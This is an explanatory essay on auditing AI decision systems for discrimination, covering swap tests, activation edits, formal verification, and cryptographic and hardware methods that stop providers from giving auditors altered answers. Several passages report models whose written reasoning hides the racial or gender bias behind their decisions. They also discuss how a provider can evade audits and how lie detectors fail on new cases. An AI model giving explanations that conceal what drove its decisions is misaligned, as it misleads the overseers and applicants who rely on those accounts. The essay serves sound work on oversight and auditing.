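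An auditor can also use the edit to find out why a decision changed. In another test, the researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signaled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signaled a White one. The four open models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse by up to 7.6 points on average. After the edit, no average gap exceeded 2.1 points in favor of either group. The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the models had probably responded to the colleges partly as signals of race. A swap test alone would show only that the college mattered. The evidence is not conclusive, because a direction derived from names may also capture what those names suggest about class.

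### Swapping the attribute inside the model

An auditor can also change an attribute inside the model, rather than neutralize it, and see whether the decision changes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, removed stated gender from 1,000 German credit profiles and pushed the model's activations toward "female" or "male". They compared this with an ordinary swap of the stated gender.

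For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary swap changed the predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.69 percentage points. The internal test gave a score of 5.11, with men as the worse risk. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the second is the rate at which the prediction changed as the researchers strengthened their intervention inside the model. But the effect also appeared in the model's outputs when the researchers signaled gender with names that belong almost exclusively to men or to women, which produced a gap of 4.26 points. The auditor could have found this gap with queries, but might not have tried those names after the first swap showed such a small difference.

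Internal tests can also mislead. In the same study, Saul-7B, a legal model, had to convict or acquit defendants based on something they had said. Pushing its activations toward "Black" gave a score of 19.7 in the direction of more convictions. The score was 4.6 when the race direction was derived from different texts. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than White ones.

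These results can all be true, because a model can respond differently to dialect and to an explicit label. But nobody edits a model's activations when it decides a real defendant's case, so an internal test is most useful for suggesting which inputs to try. A matched pair of real inputs then shows whether anyone would get a different decision.

### Can an auditor rely on the model's explanation?

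Without access to the weights, an auditor can still read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. In conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap, they found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. Again, the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One résumé described about 20 years of mostly military IT work. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described these skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the lack of experience at a modern technology company against him and recommended rejection.

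*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for such omissions. The program uses one language model to suggest features of an application that might affect a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It then creates two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite, and submits both to the model under test. The program reports a feature if it significantly changes the decisions and the tested model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the two versions receive different decisions.

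Seven models were tested on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models showed an unmentioned preference for women and five showed one for Black-sounding names, with effects of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped.

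Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses discussed one race-related feature 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its admissions responses sometimes cited an applicant's background as a reason to admit them, while its lending responses dismissed the same kind of information as irrelevant. The program found no unmentioned bias in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because the responses mentioned the features. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that the underlying biases still exist.

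The method has errors of its own. The model that checked the explanations agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. In 40 test cases, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, and the program detected the bias in 34. It can't detect a bias that neither a person nor a model has proposed. Some of the rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended feature.

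Still, the two studies agree that an explanation that never mentions race is not evidence that race played no part. Mentioning race does not prove that it mattered either, since the explanation may say only that race is irrelevant. Explanations are more useful when an auditor compares them across a matched pair, as with Williams and Baker, and looks for the same fact counting for one applicant and against the other. Asking for reasoning also changed the size of the gaps, so the auditor should test the system with the same reasoning setting the employer uses.

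### Proving that no unfair pair exists

With access to the weights, an auditor can in principle prove that a property holds for all inputs instead of testing a sample, as others have done for ordinary program code. *Fairify* (2022) aims to prove that a neural network never gives different decisions for two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, a property called noninterference.

For the hiring formula, if y is at least 1 and g is at most 1, then g − y is never positive, so the second term is zero for both groups. Both applicants in any matched pair therefore score t. This proof covers every input in that range, but it fails if y can be 0.

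Many neural networks consist largely of units like this one, which output either zero or a positive number. A unit may be off (outputting zero) for some inputs and on for others, and a verifier may have to consider the combinations of on and off units. A network with 24 such units has up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations, and one with 50 has up to about 10¹⁵. Verifiers rule out many of these by calculating the range of values each unit can take. But *FairProof* (2024), which has the model's owner compute a fairness certificate for an individual customer, notes that the computation required by the most direct method grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

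According to *FairQuant* (2024), most existing verification tools check that a small disturbance to an input leaves the decision unchanged, which is a different property from fairness. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) instead joins two copies of a network and searches for a pair of inputs on which they disagree. Each pair is a concrete example of unfairness. If the search covers every path through the network and finds no such pair, that proves none exists, but there are usually too many paths to cover.

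*NNV3* (2026) gives an idea of the current limits. It tested its fairness verifier on two networks that predict income from census data, one with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. When only the protected attribute could vary, the verifier certified 87–89% of the people tested, in under a second each.

A certificate for one person also adds little to what an auditor can learn from outputs. If the attribute has two values and the network always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can settle the question with two queries and no access to the weights. Proof becomes valuable when it covers many inputs at once. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, which often covers only the regions around given inputs, from global fairness, which covers the whole input space and so rules out every unfair pair.

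Large language models are far too large for these methods. The ones Karvonen and Marks edited have 12 to 27 billion parameters, millions of times more than the census networks. The number of possible inputs is also enormous. If just 20 positions in a résumé could each hold any of 1,000 words, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible résumés.

A proof also requires an exact definition of "differs only in sex," which a faster verifier would not provide. The definition is simple in census data, where sex is a single column. A résumé can signal sex in many places, so anyone attempting a proof would first have to list which changes to the text count as a change of sex.

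### The dispute over access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than queries. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the outputs for the tested cases without fixing the cause.

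Cen and Alur say auditors should get at least query access. Queries let an auditor test cases that have not yet arisen, and the same test works on any model that takes the same kinds of input, even if the developer changes the architecture. Queries also reveal less about a company's technology than access to the weights would. But Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, and they cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that deeper access may reveal more about how to correct a problem. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

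Cen and Alur are right that an auditor running a swap test can answer the central question directly by querying the model, at least for the files submitted. An auditor who wants to prove a violation may need nothing more. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in commercial models whose weights they did not have.

No number of pairs with matching decisions can prove that a language model never responds to race, and Casper and colleagues are right that internal access gives the auditor better ways to look for exceptions. With the weights, a program can calculate which small changes to an input would move the decision most, so the auditor can search for files whose decisions flip instead of waiting for one to turn up. For language models, though, such searches often produce unintelligible text, which would be weak evidence about real applicants.

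Access to internals could also provide some evidence that a model does not discriminate. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a program can tell from a model's activations if a user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is unlikely to treat the two groups differently. The same check could work for race, but detecting an applicant's race in the activations wouldn't show that the model discriminates, because a model can represent race without using it.

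Programs that read activations in this way may be unreliable on cases unlike those they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to recognize lies told by four large language models. These detectors were considerably more accurate when given one hidden layer as well as the text and word probabilities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. A detector for racial bias that works on one hiring prompt might similarly fail on another.

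Companies resist deeper access mainly because weights are valuable and could leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors could probably make the internal edits used by Karvonen and Marks and by Cyberey and colleagues under such an arrangement, since these require reading and changing activations but not taking a copy of the weights.

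Even the weights are only part of the system. Anyone can download the four open models in Karvonen and Marks's table, but an auditor would still need the employer's prompt to find gaps like those that appeared with details about Meta in the prompt.

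## Do the audited answers match the decisions real people get?

A swap test is informative only if the auditor gets the same answers a real applicant would. A provider that can tell which requests come from an auditor could answer them differently. Matched pairs are easy to recognise, because the provider can store applications and look for pairs that differ only in the name. An auditor who has the weights faces the same problem, because the provider chooses which weights to hand over.

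Companies have given regulators' requests special treatment before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, and deleted the ads those searches would find. Answers can also differ without any intent to deceive, for example when the auditor's account lacks a real user's history.

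### The limit of a single channel

Suppose one provider's system gives the same decision to both applications in every matched pair. A second provider's system discriminates against real applicants, but the provider sends the auditor the answers that the first system would give. The auditor cannot tell the two providers apart, however many queries it sends, because it receives the same answers from both.

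Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that no audit relying on a single interface controlled by the provider can detect altered answers if those answers meet the auditor's fairness threshold. A failed audit is still informative, because a provider has no reason to make its system look worse than it is.

To detect altered answers, the auditor needs a second source of decisions that the provider doesn't control. In hiring, applicants could give the auditor their applications and the decisions they received. The auditor would then submit the same applications through the audit interface and count the mismatches.

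The sources don't have to agree perfectly, because random outputs, model updates and hidden inputs will produce some mismatches even if the provider is honest. If these affect 5% of comparisons, an honest provider would produce about five mismatches in 100 comparisons, and it would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. If the provider had altered 20% of its answers, the auditor would expect about 23 mismatches.

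Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated system that gave women favourable decisions at only 24% of the rate for men. The altered answers raised this ratio above the 80% threshold. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries to compare the two sources detected the alteration 70% of the time, and one who used about 340 detected it every time. (Their formula gives a figure close to 100% even for 127 queries, so the 70% may be too low.)

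The provider must have no influence over the expected number of mismatches. If it persuaded the auditor in the example that a 23% mismatch rate was normal, the 23 mismatches would look unremarkable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this influence can always make the comparison useless, so they recommend estimating the expected rate from outside sources. They also advise regulators to treat an unfair system and an altered audit as separate findings, because the two call for different legal responses.

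When a company names the model behind its service, an auditor can also check whether the service uses it. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how probable the returned text is under the named model, which requires a copy of that model. When a service sent 10% of requests to a different model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that used only the named model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a study that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their outputs differed from what the named model would produce. Some of these differences may have innocent causes, such as a compressed copy of the model.

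### Hiding the auditor's choice

Godinot and colleagues protect an audit by hiding which answers the auditor reads. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of files.
2. The provider records a decision for every file. It sends the auditor a short digest that fixes these decisions without revealing them, so the auditor would notice any later change.
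3. The auditor secretly chooses a smaller audit set at random and retrieves only those decisions.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups' rates and compares it with a tolerance set in advance.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one. Suppose the provider's recorded decisions are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypted so that the provider can't read them. The provider multiplies each decision by the corresponding encrypted number and adds up the results:

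1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1

The provider can do this arithmetic without decrypting anything, so it returns an encrypted 1 that only the auditor can read. It would carry out the same steps for any other entry. Retrieving an entry from a 128-kilobyte database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, takes about a millisecond.

Here the observer is the provider instead of the auditor, so limiting what the observer sees now helps the audit. The provider cannot tell which files the auditor chose, just as the observer at the cryptographers' dinner could not tell which diner had paid. If the auditor exchanged a chosen file for one outside the audit set, no feasible computation would let the provider notice.

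### How much does hiding help?

Suppose first that the provider knows the audit set, which contains 200 files from each group. Changing one decision moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. Two changes are therefore enough to hide a gap that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. In general, the smallest number of changes that could work is:

m = (gap − tolerance) × n_min

Here n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set.

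To catch such changes, the auditor can include check queries, whose true answers they already know from another source. The probability that at least one check query reveals a change is:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

In this formula, n is the number of answers the provider could change, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query. With five check queries and q = 0.8, the auditor detects the two changes about 2% of the time.

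Now suppose that the auditor hides the 400 files among 2,000 candidates, with 1,000 from each group. The provider can no longer adjust the audit set alone. It also has to allow for an unlucky draw, so it must bring the gap in the whole candidate set well below the tolerance. The protocol's main theorem gives this number of changes for passing with probability 1 − δ:

m = (gap − tolerance + √[2 ln(4/δ)/n_min]) × N_min

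N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.209, so the provider makes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 changes, or about 220.

| | Provider knows the audit set | Audit set is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the provider could change | 400 | 2,000 |
| Answers changed | 2 | 220 |
| Share changed | 0.5% | 11% |
| Chance that five check queries detect it | 2% | 37% |

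Godinot and colleagues write that their protocol forces a provider to make many more changes, but the theorem proves only that 220 changes are enough for a 95% chance of passing, not that a provider who made fewer would fail. The formula uses a conservative bound on sampling error. If about half of each group advances, a normal approximation suggests that roughly 84 changes would give the same chance of passing, and the auditor would detect them only 16% of the time.

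Enlarging the candidate set doesn't help much by itself. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of changes required, but the share of changed answers stays the same, and detection depends on that share. Almost all the improvement comes from the margin the provider needs because it doesn't know which files count.

The theorem also doesn't cover small tolerances. To reach the 95% target, the provider must bring the gap at least 20.9 percentage points below the tolerance, but a gap can't be smaller than zero. The figure of 220 therefore applies only if the auditor tolerates a gap of at least 20.9 points. By comparison, advancing 50% of one group and 40% of another just satisfies the four-fifths rule, with a gap of 10 points.

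A strict tolerance makes it harder for a dishonest provider to pass, but an honest one can fail too. Suppose a system advances exactly half of each group in the candidate set, and the auditor checks 200 files per group and allows a gap of 5 percentage points. The system would fail about 26% of the time by chance.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of data set and protected attribute, with the tolerance set at half the original gap. The provider could not reach its target of an 80% chance of passing in any of the seven, so the results assume that it removes the gap completely. That requires changing about twice the share of answers needed to hide half the gap when the provider knows the audit set, which raised detection rates. For race in a data set on criminal defendants, the detection rate with 50 check queries rose from 68% to 90%. In a data set of social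 media posts where the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The auditor can avoid part of this problem by choosing equal numbers from each group.

Without check queries, the auditor could not detect any changes. The auditor therefore still needs a second source, though the hidden audit set makes that source more useful.

### Hiding matched pairs

The protocol measures the gap between group rates, so a swap test would need a different calculation. A swap test's flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. Changing one decision can make a pair match, which lowers the flip rate by 1 divided by the number of pairs.

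Suppose the candidate set contains 1,000 matched pairs, 5% of them flip, and the auditor tolerates a flip rate of 1%. The auditor secretly retrieves the decisions for 200 pairs. If the provider knew which pairs these were, it would have to change 8 of 400 answers, or 2%, to pass. If it didn't know, it could change 50 of 2,000 answers, or 2.5%, to remove every flip and pass whichever pairs the auditor drew. Five check queries would detect the changes 7.7% of the time in the first case and 9.6% in the second.

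Hiding the choice adds so little because the provider can still see which files in the candidate set belong together, so the protocol would have to hide the pairing as well. The auditor could include each file only once, under a randomly chosen name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their résumés. The provider would then see ordinary applications, and the auditor would compare average rates between the groups of names.

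This is much less efficient than using matched pairs. Detecting a 5-point difference could take about 1,560 applications from each group instead of about 306 pairs. The auditor would also miss flips in opposite directions unless they analysed each type of job separately.

The stronger alternative is private inference, in which the auditor encrypts the files themselves and the model processes them without decrypting them. The provider would never see the pairs, so the auditor would not need a candidate set. Godinot and colleagues chose not to require private inference because it takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model.

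### Changes after the audit

An auditor who gets honest answers still learns only about the system that gave them. Researchers often study the worst case, in which a company can change its model after the audit as long as the new model gives the same answers to the audited queries. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries protects against such a change better than random sampling.

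Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap between groups could grow after such an audit. The increase can be at least:

(N − B)/s_max

B is the number of audited people, s_max is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions could change in a way that widens the gap. Those people are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group.

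If two groups of 1,000 people each have an acceptance rate of 50%, N is 500 + 500, or 1,000. After an audit of 400 people, the gap could still grow from 0 to 60 percentage points. That limit holds only if every person audited was someone whose decision could widen the gap. A random sample of 400 would include only about 200 such people, so the gap could reach about 80 points.

Real models are less flexible than this. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the increase further but did not eliminate it. An auditor who repeats a swap test after an update should therefore use new files, because matching answers on the old ones are weak evidence of how the model treats other files.

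A company could instead announce what kind of model it plans to switch to. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes how an auditor could then identify which models of that kind would keep the gap between groups unchanged. The auditor needs only a sample of the current system's decisions, but the required sample size depends on how flexible the planned models are.

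Statisticians often measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three points on a plane in all eight possible ways but cannot do this for four. Ajarra and Basu use a smaller measure, the SP dimension, which ignores differences that don't affect the comparison between groups. For straight lines, only five of the eight labelings count as distinct. The required sample size grows in proportion to the SP dimension and roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved. Ajarra and Basu also prove that no finite sample is enough for a class with an infinite VC dimension, although any real model has a finite number of parameters.

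An update that preserves the gap can still change the flip rate, as changing the loan limit did in Teuber and Beckert's lending example. An update approved under Ajarra and Basu's method would therefore still need a new swap test.

### Pooling audits by many users

A provider would find it harder to recognise audit queries that came from many ordinary users. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each participant queries the system with their own files and shares only how many files they submitted from each of two groups and how many of those received a favourable decision. Adding up everyone's counts gives the overall gap between the groups without revealing any files.

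Some participants may work for the provider and report false counts. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make an unfair system pass. Discarding unusual reports doesn't solve this, because an honest auditor may have unusual files. A hospital and a software company, for instance, receive very different job applications.

Biswas and colleagues instead compare each participant's latest report with that participant's earlier ones. They give the new report a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is the number of standard deviations between its counts and what the earlier reports predict. A report that is three standard deviations off gets a sixteenth of the weight of one that matches the prediction.

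A test of this defence used a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones. An unfair system passed 97% of simulated audits without the defence and 3% with it. When 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest, systems with large or moderate gaps still never passed, but one with a gap of only 6 points passed 20% of the time. These results assume that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate.

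They also assume that the provider treats the participants' queries like ordinary traffic. In a swap test, no participant should therefore submit both versions of a file. The organisers could send the two versions through different people's accounts, chosen at random, and have each participant report only totals for each group. Differences between the accounts' histories would then add noise, so the test would need more files.

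### Proving which model made a decision

Cryptography can remove the need to trust that the audited model is the deployed one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the provider publishes a commitment to its model. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, but the provider can't later claim that it was made from different ones.

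The provider then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the committed model gave equal decisions on at least 99% of the auditor's matched pairs. After the audit, the provider attaches a similar proof to each real decision, showing that the committed model produced it from the applicant's file. If the provider switched models, it could not produce a valid proof.

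The provider should commit to a model before the auditor chooses the test files. Luck and colleagues warn that if the provider knows the files before committing, a valid certificate for those files may not hold for new ones. The files should also be independent of the model and its training data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests choosing them with a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the commitment. Its method covers the share of inputs for which a slight change alters the decision, and the flip rate is a measure of this kind.

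Decisions depend on more than the weights, so the provider would also have to commit to the system prompt, the cutoff and the router, and the proof for each applicant would have to cover the hidden inputs. If the model samples its words at random, the auditor and provider also need a way to choose the random numbers that neither can influence.

These proofs used to be too slow for large models, but they are quickly getting faster. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) to create a proof, and between milliseconds and seconds to check it. At those rates, creating a proof for a 1,000-token application takes about 20 seconds to 15 minutes.

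| System | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to create a proof, 2.4 seconds to check it |
| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | About 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which supports fairness audits | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 138 to 206 seconds for the commitment, 41 to 59 seconds for the proof, under half a second to check it |
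| DeepProve, as measured in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2, small to large | 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a graphics processor |

Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM was on a 13-billion-parameter model. Part of the difference comes from better hardware, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) does hide them, and is intended to provide proofs for commercial language-model services. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that needs much less computation, in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate results and reveals only a sample of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about how models behave as well as on cryptography.

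A provider could also save money by proving only some of its decisions. It would commit to each decision at the time, and an auditor would later pick a random sample for it to prove. If 2% of decisions had come from a different model, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. For applications of 1,000 tokens, those 150 proofs would take between 50 minutes and 38 hours at the rates above.

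### Secure hardware

A faster alternative is to use special processors that run a program in an isolated area of memory, which even the computer's operator cannot read or change through software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what such a processor is running. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint of the program and its settings. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine processor, and the random number shows that the report is new.

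An auditor could record the model's fingerprint during a swap test, and applicants or regulators could later check that the same fingerprint comes with real decisions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this approach to let a company show, for example in court, that an audit covered the model it used. Any update to the model changes the fingerprint, so even a harmless correction would require a new audit or a rule that allows the change.

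The hardware has become much more practical. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran slowly on ordinary processors, and its developers expected a version with suitable graphics processors to take about five times as long as normal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

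This speed requires everyone to trust the manufacturer, whose keys make the signatures credible. Allen and colleagues also point out that the fast designs give up protection against physical attacks. This matters for an audit because the provider, or a cloud company it pays, usually has physical control of the machines.
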